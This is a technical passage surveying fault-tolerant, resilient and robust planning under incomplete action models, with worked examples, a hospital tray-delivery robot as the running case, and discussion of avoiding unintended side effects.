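The initial state is (*s*₀, 0), and (*s*, *f*) is a goal state whenever *s* is one. A plan is *n*-fault tolerant exactly when it is a strong policy for this new problem. Once the counter reaches *n*, only primary effects remain, so the planner doesn't have to handle unlimited failures. However, the new state space is *n* + 1 times as large as the original.

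If the robot only has to get the tray to the ward, retrying "carry" works for every fault budget. With a budget of two, for example, "carry" must succeed by the third attempt. If the soup also has to stay in the bowl, the robot can't survive even one fault, because it can't undo a spill. If it has reliable actions for bringing the tray back and refilling the bowl, but only one spare portion of soup, it can survive one fault but not two. The maximum number of faults a plan can survive therefore depends on how much redundancy the system has.

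A planner can find an ordinary plan and then check whether that plan is 1-fault tolerant by looking for a recovery plan for each fault along the way. If the plan has *k* steps and each step can go wrong in *m* ways, the check takes at most *km* extra calls to a classical planner. But if some fault has no recovery, the planner has to start again with a different plan, and it may have to try a great many.

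### A spacecraft, a power network and a steel plant

Jensen and colleagues tested the idea on models of real systems, always with a budget of one fault. Their model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft originally contained four errors. Only two could stay, because the electrical system lacked the redundancy to recover from the others. They take this as a sign that even one-fault tolerance demands much more than a weak plan. The guarantee of surviving one fault therefore covers only the two errors left in the model.

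One way to plan is to treat the problem with the counter as an ordinary strong planning problem. Another is to build two plans backwards from the goal, a main plan for when nothing has gone wrong and a recovery plan for after a fault. An action is added to the main plan only when the recovery plan covers every fault of that action. The second method was about twice as fast on the spacecraft, on a model of restoring power after a network failure (PSR), and on an invented power plant. However, it doesn't always find the shortest solution. In one small example, its plan takes up to four steps when three would be enough.

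The third real system was the SIDMAR steel plant in Ghent, where the task was to treat and cast two ladles of steel. A failed move changes nothing, and later moves may still work, but a failed treatment permanently breaks the machine. Only one of four algorithms performed well under a 500-second limit: the one that planned separately for recovery and used a distance estimate to guide its search. Without that estimate, planning separately for recovery was no longer faster than ordinary strong planning.

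Guidance alone was not enough, because a fault can put the system in a state far from the one the plan was heading for. Jensen and colleagues isolated this effect using a grid where a fault swaps the agent's two coordinates. The guided algorithm without separate recovery planning took more than 500 seconds beyond the first three grid sizes. On a sliding-tile puzzle, where a fault leaves the tile in place, the guided algorithms with and without separate recovery planning performed about equally well.

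The steel plant has five machines. Machines 1 and 4 do one treatment, machines 2 and 5 another, and machine 3 a third. In the model, every machine except machine 3 can break, presumably because machine 3 has no substitute. If it could break, no plan that needed it would be 1-fault tolerant. As with the spacecraft, the guarantee exists partly because the model leaves out faults that no plan could survive. Judging such a guarantee therefore requires both the fault budget and the list of excluded faults.

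### A robot with flat tyres

In *Fault Tolerant Planning: Complexity and Compilation*, Domshlak (2013) generalises the split between normal and faulty outcomes. A function *F* gives each outcome *e* a number of exceptions, with *F*(*e*) = 0 for a normal outcome. The total for an execution *ρ* is the sum over its outcomes:

*F*(*ρ*) = *F*(*e*₀) + *F*(*e*₁) + *F*(*e*₂) + …

A policy is a κ-plan if every execution with *F*(*ρ*) ≤ κ ends at the goal. An action may now have several normal outcomes, and a single outcome may count as several exceptions. For "carry", the modeller could count one exception if the tray stays put, one if the soup spills, and two if both happen.

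This function restores some of the information about frequency that a nondeterministic model loses. For example, the modeller can mark a spill as exceptional in the smooth corridor, where it is rare, and as normal on the ramp, where it is common. If the goal forbids spilled soup, a planner with a budget of zero will choose the corridor.

Domshlak illustrates κ-plans with a robot that has to drive from location 1 to location 5. The roads from location 1 to locations 2 and 3 are safe. On the other roads, the robot normally arrives without trouble, but it may get a flat tyre and either still arrive or stay where it was. The robot starts without a spare, and locations 2 and 3 have one each.

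| Budget | Plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | Drive through 3 and 4 to 5 |
| 1 | Take the same route, but pick up the spare at 3 |
| 2 | Fetch the spare at 2, return to 1, pick up the other at 3, then drive on |
| 3 | None, because a third flat tyre can leave the robot stranded |

Comparing budgets shows what a plan needs to survive each extra fault. Surviving the first flat tyre takes one more action, and surviving the second takes a detour. The last row also means that the problem has no strong or strong cyclic solution, so a planner searching for either would report failure and leave the robot without a plan.

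Domshlak proves that if a κ-plan exists and every action has at least one normal outcome, there is also a κ-plan that chooses actions from the state alone, without counting earlier faults. When a plan prescribes different actions in the same state after different numbers of faults, the planner can use the action for the smaller number in both cases, since that action had to work with more faults still possible.

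The theorem is useful in practice because a plan that counts faults can take needless risks. In one of Domshlak's examples, the agent has two actions in its starting state. If the first fails, the agent stays where it is, and if the second fails, it reaches a dead end. A valid plan for a budget of one fault tries the first action and, if that fails, switches to the second, because the budget is then used up and another fault is treated as impossible. Retrying the first action instead gives a strong cyclic policy, which keeps the goal reachable after any number of faults. A modeller should therefore ask for a plan that doesn't count faults whenever one exists.

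### One normal outcome or two

The difficulty of finding a κ-plan depends on the largest number of normal outcomes that any action has:

| Normal outcomes per action | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | Is there a κ-plan? | PSPACE-complete, like classical planning |
| At most one | Is there a κ-plan whose executions all have polynomial length, for a fixed κ? | in NP |
| Two | Is there a κ-plan? | EXPTIME-hard |

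When each action has one normal outcome, an execution can branch only when a fault occurs, and at most κ faults are allowed. Domshlak's algorithm follows the normal outcomes one after another. At each step, it checks every possible fault by calling itself with fewer faults allowed. At most κ of these calls are open at once, and each stores only a state and a step counter, so the algorithm needs little memory.

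The bound on plan size follows from counting executions. Suppose no execution is longer than 20 steps and each action has one possible fault. Then there is one execution without faults, at most 20 with one fault and at most 400 with two. The count grows quickly with the fault budget, but for a fixed budget it is polynomial in the maximum execution length.

When actions have two normal outcomes, an execution can branch at every step without using any of the failure budget. Actions with more than two are no worse, because a series of two-outcome actions can imitate them. Domshlak notes that actions for gathering information have more than one normal outcome. For example, when the robot checks whether the ward has a free table, both answers are normal.

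### Using a classical planner

When each action has one normal outcome and a limited number of faults, Domshlak can translate the whole task into a classical planning problem that contains a copy of the facts for each number of faults. The planner has to reach the goal in every copy it opens.

Take a robot that is at location *x* with one spare tyre and wants to be somewhere else. Driving either works or leaves it at *x* with a flat tyre. For a budget of one, the only plan has five steps:

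1. Drive in copy 0. The robot has now left *x* in copy 0. The same step opens copy 1, in which the robot is still at *x* with a flat tyre.
2. Change the tyre in copy 1.
3. Drive in copy 1. The budget is used up, so this drive works.
4. Close copy 1, because the goal holds there.
5. Close copy 0 for the same reason.

A program can read the branching plan directly off this list: drive, and if the tyre goes flat, change it and drive again. The planner must finish the copy with the most faults before returning to one with fewer, so it can reuse the copies. A budget of κ therefore takes κ + 1 copies if each action has at most one fault. If actions have up to *b* outcomes, the translation uses κ(*b* − 1) + 1 copies. For example, "carry" has four outcomes, so a budget of two takes seven copies.

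Domshlak tested the translation on 30 driving tasks, on grids of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 locations with ten spare tyres placed at random. All but one had no strong plan. He gave the translated tasks to a classical planner, Fast Downward, and the versions with a fault counter to Contingent-FF, which looks for strong plans. Each had ten minutes to find a plan or prove that none exists. The numbers of tasks decided were:

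| Budget | Contingent-FF, with fault counter | Fast Downward, after translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 |

The difference is large, but the tasks all come from one family, in which the only effect of a fault is the loss of a tyre. For systems of this kind, planning for a few faults seems practical.

### Failures that rule out a retry

In a model with a fault counter, an action that has failed may work next time. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi et al., 2023) instead assumes that a failed action changes nothing and that the agent can never use it again. This assumption suits failures such as a jammed gripper or a blocked road.

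They define resilience one state at a time. A state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal. A goal state is *k*-resilient for every *k*. Any other state is *k*-resilient, for *k* of at least one, if it has an applicable action that meets two conditions:

- If the action succeeds, the next state is *k*-resilient.
- If the action fails, the current state is (*k* − 1)-resilient without that action.

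In one example, a traveller moves between seven places by car, train and plane and wants to reach G. Place D is 2-resilient because the traveller can drive to G, take the train to G if driving fails, and drive to F and take a train from there if both fail. Place F is 0-resilient because that train is the only way to continue.

The two kinds of budget can give very different answers. A hospital robot whose only action is "carry" can survive any number of failed attempts under a fault counter, but not a single one under this definition. The fault counter suits intermittent faults, and this definition suits lasting ones. If a robot has both kinds of fault, the modeller can use a fault counter and add a fact that disables an action after a lasting failure. Aineto and colleagues point out that fault-tolerant planning can express their problem in this way.

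Resilient planning needs only an ordinary classical model, so the modeller doesn't have to write any failure outcomes. For instance, a filling station that turns out to be closed can be represented without adding facts about its fuel supply and card reader. The drawback is that failures never change anything, so the approach can represent a tray that stays in the kitchen but not a spill.

Their algorithm, RESPLAN, asks a classical planner for a plan and then examines the states along it. For each one, it removes the next action and checks whether the state is still resilient with a smaller budget. They compared it with two FOND planners, MyND and Geffner and Geffner's FOND-SAT, on 136 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. The planners found resilient plans for this many problems:

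| Failures to survive | RESPLAN | MyND | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All the plans that survive three or four failures come from 30 problems the researchers built with plenty of spare vehicles and equipment. For the other 106 problems, taken from planning competitions, RESPLAN found 56 plans that survive one failure, 12 that survive two and none that survive more. MyND was better at proving that no plan exists. For four failures, it produced 15 proofs and RESPLAN produced nine. A later paper, also called *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Rovetta, 2025), describes work on this weakness in RESPLAN. The work uses landmarks, which are things every plan must achieve at some point, to calculate an upper limit on how resilient a state can be. Extending resilience to time and resources remains future work.

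### Faults with a common cause

A budget of one or two faults is reasonable if faults are rare and independent. If each of 20 actions independently fails with probability 0.01, the chance of more than one fault is about 1.7%, and the chance of more than two is about 0.1%. Pineda and colleagues (2013) study a probabilistic version of the problem in *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*. Their planner prepares for a bounded number of faults and replans during execution, which can give near-optimal results even when more faults occur than the bound allows.

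The calculation changes if faults share a cause. Suppose that on one trip in a hundred a software error makes all 20 actions fail. The chance of more than two faults rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Raising the budget from two to ten hardly reduces it, because the larger budget covers more independent faults but not an error that causes 20 at once.

This affects the guarantee for the traveller at D. Under the definition, D survives any two failures. Suppose the car breaks down and the line from D to G is closed. Driving to G and taking the direct train both fail. The remaining route starts with a drive to F, which also fails because it needs the same car. Two causes have produced three failures, and the traveller is stuck. The model has separate actions for the two drives, so banning one after a breakdown leaves the other available to the planner.

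A modeller can correct this by representing the cause. For example, one exceptional outcome of driving makes "the car has broken down" true, and every drive action requires it to be false. The breakdown then counts as one fault and disables every drive action. Likewise, in the steel plant model, a broken machine stays broken and counts only once. The modeller needs to know which actions depend on the same part, power supply or software, and the hazard analysis used to list the outcomes is a good place to look.

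Correcting a model to include shared causes of faults usually lowers the number of faults that a plan can survive. Aineto and colleagues suggest comparing alternative models of a problem by resilience and preferring those that allow more resilient plans. This is risky because a model that omits shared causes will tend to score better than one that includes them.

A single fault budget for the whole plan can also be unsuitable for long tasks. A budget of two faults may be enough for a robot that makes one trip, but too small for one that works all day. Domshlak mentions limiting the number of faults per action instead of the total. The problem then stays in PSPACE, but the NP result and the translation into classical planning no longer apply.

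### One fault that is too many

The budget limits the number of faults, regardless of their severity. A tray left in the kitchen and a bowl of hot soup spilled on a patient each count as one fault. If the goal mentions only the tray, a plan can be fault tolerant even though one of the faults it tolerates scalds a patient.

*F* can take any value, but it measures how far an outcome departs from normal operation, not how severe it is. An execution counts only if its total stays within the budget. If a modeller gives the scalding a high value, such as ten, to mark it as severe, a planner with a budget of two will ignore it altogether.

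To make plans guard against a rare disaster, such as someone being scalded, the modeller should give the disaster the number zero and add to the goal that nobody has been scalded. Every κ-plan, even one for a budget of zero, must then either avoid the actions that can scald someone or make them safe first, for example by putting a lid on the bowl. The planner also still considers the disaster after other faults have used up the budget.

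This treatment has two drawbacks. An action with a disaster among its normal outcomes has at least two normal outcomes, so the favourable complexity results no longer apply. There may also be no plan that meets the requirement, for instance if there is no lid and every route can end in a spill. Someone then has to decide whether to change the equipment, accept the risk or leave the soup in the kitchen. Marking the scalding as exceptional again would produce a plan but would not reduce the danger.

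## Outcomes the model leaves out

A plan's guarantee covers only the outcomes in the model. A plan that survives any two faults may still fail the first time the tray knocks the ward door shut, because no outcome of "carry" in the model closes the door. A larger fault budget doesn't help, since it covers only faults the modeller listed.

For the door, the model already includes the right fact and lacks only an outcome. The robot's sensors will show a shut door, which matches none of the predicted next states, so the robot can detect the mismatch and replan. If hot soup splashes a patient, no fact in the model can record it. The state looks the same as after any other messy delivery, so the robot carries on. A missing fact is therefore harder to discover than a missing outcome, and most methods for filling gaps assume that the modeller has already chosen the right facts.

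### Effects that are possible but unconfirmed

A modeller may suspect that an action has some effect without being sure. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, use a language called incomplete STRIPS that can record such suspicions. Each fact is a known, possible or impossible precondition of an action, and the same three labels apply to what the action makes true and what it makes false. The modeller lists only the known and possible entries, and the rest count as impossible.

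Each "possible" entry is an open annotation, which is either correct or not. With *k* open annotations there are 2ᵏ candidate models, one of which is the true one. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, score a plan π by its robustness, the total probability of the candidates *D* in which it reaches the goal:

*R*(π) = Σ Pr(*D*), over all *D* in which π reaches the goal.

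The modeller can give each annotation a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the annotation is correct. The default is ½. If the annotations are independent, a candidate's probability is the product of w for each annotation it includes and 1 − w for each one it leaves out.

An example with the same structure as one of theirs has three annotations. The floor is wet, and the robot's plan is to try "carry" and then call a porter. "Carry" normally delivers the tray, but the modeller has three doubts:

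- "Carry" may need a dry floor.
- Calling the porter may get the tray delivered.
- Calling the porter may leave the ward door shut.

| Does "carry" need a dry floor? | Does the porter deliver? | Candidate models | Does the tray reach the ward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 2 | yes |
| no | no | 2 | yes |
| yes | yes | 2 | yes |
| yes | no | 2 | no |

Each row covers two candidates, one where the door ends up shut and one where it doesn't. The plan works in six of the eight, so with equal weights its robustness is 0.75. If the modeller is 90% sure that "carry" needs a dry floor, the plan fails with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its robustness drops to 0.55. The door annotation doesn't affect the score, because neither the goal nor any later action depends on the door.

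The score also depends on what happens when the robot attempts an action whose precondition doesn't hold. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attempt changes nothing and the plan continues, which is why calling the porter as a backup raises the number of surviving candidates from four to six. Weber and Bryce, in their planner DeFault, assume that such an attempt ruins the whole plan, in which case the backup adds nothing. The assumption should match the real robot, which might stop at the edge of a wet floor or skid and drop the tray.

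DeFault attaches to each action and fact a formula describing the candidates in which that action or fact fails, so it doesn't have to go through the candidates one by one. In one of Weber and Bryce's examples, a three-step plan has five open annotations in its actions, which gives 32 candidates. There are three explanations for why the plan could fail: the first action needs a fact that is false at the start, the first action destroys a fact that the second needs, or the second destroys a fact that the third turns out to need. The plan succeeds in only six candidates. DeFault can compare plans by counting explanations instead of failing candidates, which takes less computation, and this version solved more problems.

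Planning around the gaps reduced the number of problems solved in Weber and Bryce's tests, from 1,751 with a version of the planner that ignored the annotations to 1,075 with a version that counted the simplest explanations. When the two versions' plans were compared, the second version's plan succeeded under more candidates in 629 cases and the first version's in 155. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) describes PISA, a later planner that uses the robustness score itself to guide its search. PISA produced better plans than a leading planner for incomplete models, and produced them faster, in most of the domains tested.

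All of this depends on someone having suspected the effect. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses models that lack some features and have no annotation marking what is missing. Its program uses recorded behaviour from human users to find a set of candidate models, then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. The researchers tested it by removing some features from complete models, and features that a designer has actually overlooked may be harder to recover.

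### An unknown effect and a varying one

A possible effect in incomplete STRIPS looks much like a `oneof`, but whether it occurs is unknown and stays the same on every attempt. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a robot's gripper may have an internal problem that stops it from lifting heavy balls. If the chance of a problem is 50%, the chance of lifting a heavy ball at least once is 50% whether the robot tries once or five times. If each attempt instead succeeded independently with probability 0.5, five attempts would raise that chance to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

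Writing this doubt as a `oneof` creates the same false guarantee as with the broken wheel. A correct translation adds a hidden fact that never changes, such as "the gripper can lift heavy balls", and makes the effect conditional on it. Nguyen and colleagues use such hidden facts to turn their problem into one that an existing probabilistic planner can solve. The robot can't observe the hidden fact beforehand, so the problem is no longer a FOND problem.

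The opposite confusion makes an agent disregard a real danger. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, resolves annotations as it acts. If the state changes, Goalie concludes that the action worked. It then confirms every possible effect it saw and rules out every one it would have seen had it occurred. If nothing changes, Goalie allows that an unmet precondition may have blocked the action or that the action may have worked without a visible effect.

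This reasoning is correct for effects that always occur or never occur. If the modeller marks "the soup is spilled" as a possible effect of "carry", Goalie would rule out spills permanently after one delivery without a spill. A spill that happens only on some trips belongs in a `oneof`, even if the modeller has never seen a spill.

### A catch-all outcome

Another approach is to allow for other outcomes without specifying them. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, wrote a program that learns the effects of a simulated gripper's actions on piles of blocks. When a tall stack falls over, the blocks can land in too many arrangements to list in practice, but leaving them all out would make a collapse impossible in the model.

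One solution is a "noise" outcome, which has a probability but no list of changes. In one example rule, trying to pick up a block that rests on another block succeeds with probability 0.7, changes nothing with probability 0.1 and leads to noise with probability 0.2. A default rule covers every situation that the other rules don't, and its only outcomes are "no change" and noise.

Because noise has no list of changes, the model can no longer give an exact probability for each next state. Pasula and colleagues use a lower bound instead. They choose a small number *p*_min and treat noise as if it led to each state with at least that probability:

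P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ≥ *p*_min · P(noise) + Σ P(*oᵢ*), over the listed outcomes *oᵢ* that lead to *s*′.

The value of *p*_min affects which accidents the program describes explicitly. The program scores a set of rules by how well they predict the examples, on a logarithmic scale, and subtracts half a point for each condition or change the rules mention. With *p*_min at one in ten million, the value used in the experiments, leaving an example as noise lowers the score by about seven points. Even an accident seen only once therefore scores better as its own outcome than as noise if it involves fewer than about 14 changes, but a collapsing stack can easily involve more.

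Noise also includes changes that a rule cannot describe. In one example, the program learns that picking up a block works nine times in ten and results in noise otherwise. In the noise cases, the block falls onto the table, but the rule has no variable that refers to the table. A further search step can add one, and the fall can then become an ordinary outcome. A high noise probability is therefore a useful warning, and a modeller can check the examples behind it for a missing object or fact.

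A planner can't prepare for a noise outcome because the model doesn't specify the state that follows. If "carry" ends in noise, the tray might be anywhere and the soup may have spilled, so the planner can't choose the next action or tell whether the goal is still reachable. It can use only the probability of noise, for example to prefer actions that are less likely to end in it. A plan of ten steps, each with a noise probability of 0.1, has about a 35% chance of avoiding noise. Pasula and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave such events undescribed if they are too unlikely to matter in planning. This is reasonable for toy blocks but not for hot soup in a hospital, where even an unlikely spill could burn someone.

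In a model without probabilities, a catch-all outcome that literally meant "anything could happen" would make every state a possible next state, including any dead ends. If the model had a dead end, no policy that relied on the action could be strong cyclic. A modeller could instead have the catch-all add a single fact, "something unexpected has happened", after which the only allowed action is to stop and call a person. The robot would treat any state that matches no listed outcome this way. The planner can include the call in the policy, but the person has to work out the recovery.

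### Learning outcomes from execution

A program can learn an action's description from observations of it instead of guessing at missing entries. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) track every description consistent with the observations so far and use this set to build a pessimistic model and an optimistic one.

The pessimistic model requires every condition that was true in all the successful attempts, while the optimistic model requires only the conditions that failures have shown to be necessary. Suppose "carry" has worked twice, both times with the door open, once on a dry floor and once on a wet one. The pessimistic model requires an open door but not a dry floor, and the optimistic model requires neither. If "carry" then fails with the door shut and everything else the same as in one of the successful attempts, both models will require an open door.

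For effects, Aineto and Scala prove that a set of changes *h* explains a move from state *s* to state *s*′ exactly when

*s*′ ∖ *s* ⊆ *h* ⊆ *s*′.

The effect must include everything that changed, and it may include anything that is true afterwards. The soup is in the bowl after a clean delivery, so the effect of "carry" could still include putting spilled soup back in the bowl. A trip that starts and ends with spilled soup rules this out.

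The pessimistic model is sound, so its plans work in reality, but it may miss other plans that would work. The optimistic model is complete, so it contains a plan whenever a real one exists, but some of its plans fail. Aineto and Scala can write the optimistic model as a nondeterministic one, in which an effect that the examples haven't settled may or may not occur. With enough examples, both models converge on the true one.

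The proof assumes that the true model is deterministic, so this nondeterminism represents what the program hasn't learned yet and disappears as it learns. The method fails when an action's outcomes really do vary. If "carry" causes a spill on one delivery but not on another, the program rules out both the descriptions that list spilling as an effect and those that don't, so no consistent description is left.

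Verma and colleagues allow for variation in outcomes by having their program repeat each test run. They also argue that programs that only observe can learn incorrect models, because they can't create the situations that would correct those models. A program that chooses its own tests can put the robot on a wet floor and see what happens. The number of repetitions is set in advance, and it limits how rare an outcome the program is likely to find.

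### How many runs a rare outcome needs

If an outcome has probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Probability per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
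| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

By the same calculation, three hundred trips without a spill are still compatible with a spill rate of about 1%, so they don't justify deleting the spill from the model. Verma and colleagues' program sets probabilities to the observed frequencies, so it would give the spill a probability of zero.

These figures apply to runs in which the outcome is possible. Suppose the floor is wet on one trip in twenty, and soup spills on one in a hundred of those trips and never on a dry floor. Someone who only watches needs about 6,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing a spill, while someone who wets the floor before every trip needs 299.

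Running thousands of trips is practical in a simulator, but a simulator produces only the outcomes its programmers built in. If it treats soup as a solid object fixed to the tray, the soup will never spill, however many trips are run.

### Revising a description after repeated failure

An action can also change after deployment. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) describes an agent that keeps a fixed-length log of its recent actions and compares each result with the expected one. If an action fails too often in the log, the agent writes a new description for it and uses a planner to repair the plans that depended on the old one.

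In the paper's example, a robot patrols between waypoints while debris builds up on the route from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1. In one version of the log, the robot reaches waypoint 1 once, then ends up at waypoint 3 twice, then returns to its start twice. The agent weights the four failures 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that recent ones count more. Ending up at waypoint 3 scores 1 + 2 = 3 and returning to the start scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent now describes the move as changing nothing. The patrol plan can then go through waypoint 3 instead.

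This procedure suits lasting obstructions much better than occasional failures, because the new description again has a single outcome. An action that works half the time will appear in the model as always working or never working. The log's length is also fixed to keep occasional failures from adding up over a long period, so a spill on one trip in a hundred would never trigger a revision.

The procedure misses side effects of successful actions. The agent records a success whenever the expected effects occur, and it writes new descriptions only from failures. If a robot spilled soup every time it delivered a tray, the agent would record each delivery as a success and never describe the spill.

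*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) addresses this kind of side effect. In its example, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge. If the sponge is dirty, the plate gets dirtier, and if a soda can is standing on the plate, wiping knocks it off. The action names only the sponge and the plate, so the program has to learn when each effect occurs and which other objects it changes.

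The program starts with simple hypotheses, such as that an effect always occurs or never does, and adds conditions only when the observations call for them. It chooses actions on whose results the leading hypotheses disagree most. A hypothesis with *c* conditions and *e* wrong predictions gets the score

*c* log α + *e* log ε,

where α and ε are settings between 0 and 1. A wrong prediction lowers the score without eliminating the hypothesis, so one faulty sensor reading can't remove the correct description. On six benchmark domains, the learned models solved substantially more tasks than those of earlier methods, and the researchers also tested the program on two tasks with a real robot arm.

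The program can miss rare outcomes because it tolerates faulty readings. It assumes that an effect always occurs when its conditions hold, so it can't distinguish a random spill from a sensor error. After one spill in a hundred trips, the hypothesis "carrying never spills soup" has been wrong only once and will probably remain the best one. To learn an effect, the program also needs a chain of relations in the model between the affected object and the objects that the action names. It can learn about the can because the can is on the plate, but it couldn't learn that wiping wakes a patient if the model contains no relation between patients and plates.

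### Models written by language models

Language models can write PDDL from a description in ordinary English, so a modeler might have them fill in the outcomes too. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle missing information when they write PDDL for a classical planner. In one task, an agent has to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. Some runs included statistics, for example that one room is west of another 83% of the time.

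A cautious version of the system recorded only what the agent had observed, while a bolder version filled in every missing connection with an assumption. The two solved similar shares of the problems, but the cautious one usually had far fewer failed attempts. With the statistics, the bolder version needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model. Huang and colleagues found that the language models treated the statistics almost as facts. If a route uses three connections that each exist 83% of the time, independently of one another, the route exists only 57% of the time.

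Every action in these tests had a single outcome, and the uncertainty was about the layout, so the tests give only indirect evidence about failure outcomes. Still, the same habit applied to actions would turn "carrying the tray usually works" into an action that always works. Ordinary PDDL encourages this because each fact in it is either true or false.

Automatic checks are unlikely to catch such an omission. In the experiment, the language model got another chance when the planner couldn't read or solve its description. A description of "carry" without a spill is readable and easier to solve than one with a spill. The checks also missed a more obvious mistake. Even with full information, the cautious version sometimes failed to update the agent's location in its PDDL, which lowered its success rate.

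If a modeller uses a language model to suggest failures, it seems safest to treat each suggestion as unconfirmed and to decide separately whether it describes an effect that is unknown or one that varies.

### Penalties for effects outside the model

All of these methods describe outcomes using facts that the model already has or that somebody can supply. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, survey ways to avoid unwanted effects even when the model has no facts for them. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians. Its route is the fastest, but its model doesn't represent whether pedestrians get splashed.

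The survey gives three reasons for such gaps. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, a system may operate somewhere different from where its designers tested it, and people mind different side effects. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. Side effects that don't stop the agent from finishing its task are typically the hardest to foresee.

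In one approach, the agent learns a penalty for taking particular actions in particular states. The penalties come from feedback, such as a nurse's complaint whenever the robot takes the ramp, and the original model stays in use for the task itself. The agent then looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that do the task nearly as well as possible. If *V*(π) is the value of policy π for the task, *V*\* is the best achievable value and *N*(π) is the expected penalty, the agent solves

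minimise *N*(π), subject to *V*(π) ≥ *V*\* − δ.

The slack δ is the largest loss in task performance that the designers accept. Suppose the ramp takes 10 minutes and has a penalty of 5, the corridor takes 11 minutes and has a penalty of 1, and a path outside takes 15 minutes and has no penalty. With a slack of two minutes the robot takes the corridor, and with no slack it takes the ramp.

The robot never considers the path outside, no matter how serious the accidents in the corridor are. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore call this approach unsuitable for safety-critical effects. They expect designers to handle those by changing the model itself and testing it thoroughly before redeploying the system.

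The penalty applies to the action, not to its outcomes, so the robot can learn to avoid the ramp without learning what goes wrong there. This works well if the model contains the conditions that trigger the side effect. If soup splashes people only during visiting hours and the model doesn't include the time of day, the robot can learn only one penalty for the corridor, which will be too high outside visiting hours and too low during them. Feedback can also be biased or late, and collecting it takes up people's time. People can complain about a side effect only after it happens, so learning the penalty for a rare one takes at least as many trips as observing it.

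A penalty can only discourage an action, but sometimes the model leaves out an outcome that the agent needs. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and wouldn't move. The cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward startles the birds into leaving. A penalty for waiting would not have supplied this fact, and the problem ended only when the developers added it.

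## Finding side effects the goal does not mention

Even when the model includes a side effect, a planner can cause it if the goal does not mention it. The goal "the tray is in the ward" is satisfied in four of the eight states of the three-fact model, and the soup is spilled in two of those four. A planner treats all four as equally good, so it can predict every spill correctly and still send the robot by the route with more spills if that route is one step shorter.

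Adding "the soup is not spilled" to the goal solves the problem for that one fact. But someone has to think of every fact whose change would matter, and a strict requirement may leave the robot with no plan.

### Goals written for learned models

The problem rarely appears in hand-built models. The same people usually write the model and the goal together, so the model has few facts and the goal covers the ones that matter. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that this will no longer hold when programs learn models from data.

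Suppose a hospital buys a robot whose learned model has 400 facts. A nurse who enters the goal "tray in the ward" has never seen the list, so she doesn't know which facts to add to the goal to keep the soup in the bowl. She may also misread a fact she does find. The paper's example is a learned predicate called "small", where the user doesn't know how small an object has to be. She may not think of spills at all, though she probably would have if she had written the "carry" action herself. And she may expect the robot to use common sense, as a human porter would, especially if she can instruct it in ordinary English.

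A large vocabulary also lets a program search all 400 facts for changes that nobody requested. The position paper's claim about goal setters is a prediction with no experiment to support it. Standard planning benchmarks can't test the claim because they assume that goals are complete.

### Conditions to leave alone and conditions to restore

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed standing instructions that apply whatever the goal is. In one of their examples, a software agent that must reduce disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

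Their first instruction, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make C false at any point. Let W₀ be the initial state and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each action. If C contains variables, such as "file *f*", θ stands for any way of filling them in, and ⊨ means "makes true". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

The second instruction, restore(C), applies only to the final state and gives way to the goal G:

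if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The robot must refuse a delivery that would break a dont-disturb condition, but it may break a restore condition if the goal requires it. Both instructions apply only to conditions that hold at the start, so they cannot contradict each other. For example, dont-disturb conditions for "the door is open" and "the door is shut" together require the robot to leave the door as it is.

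Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of its effects against each dont-disturb condition. If "carry" always spills soup on a wet floor, the planner has up to four options:

- Ignore the threat, if the soup was already spilled at the start.
- Prevent the effect, by having the robot dry the floor first.
- Satisfy the condition in another way, if its wording allows this. A condition that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape lets the agent delete a file after copying it.
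- Reject the action and look for another.

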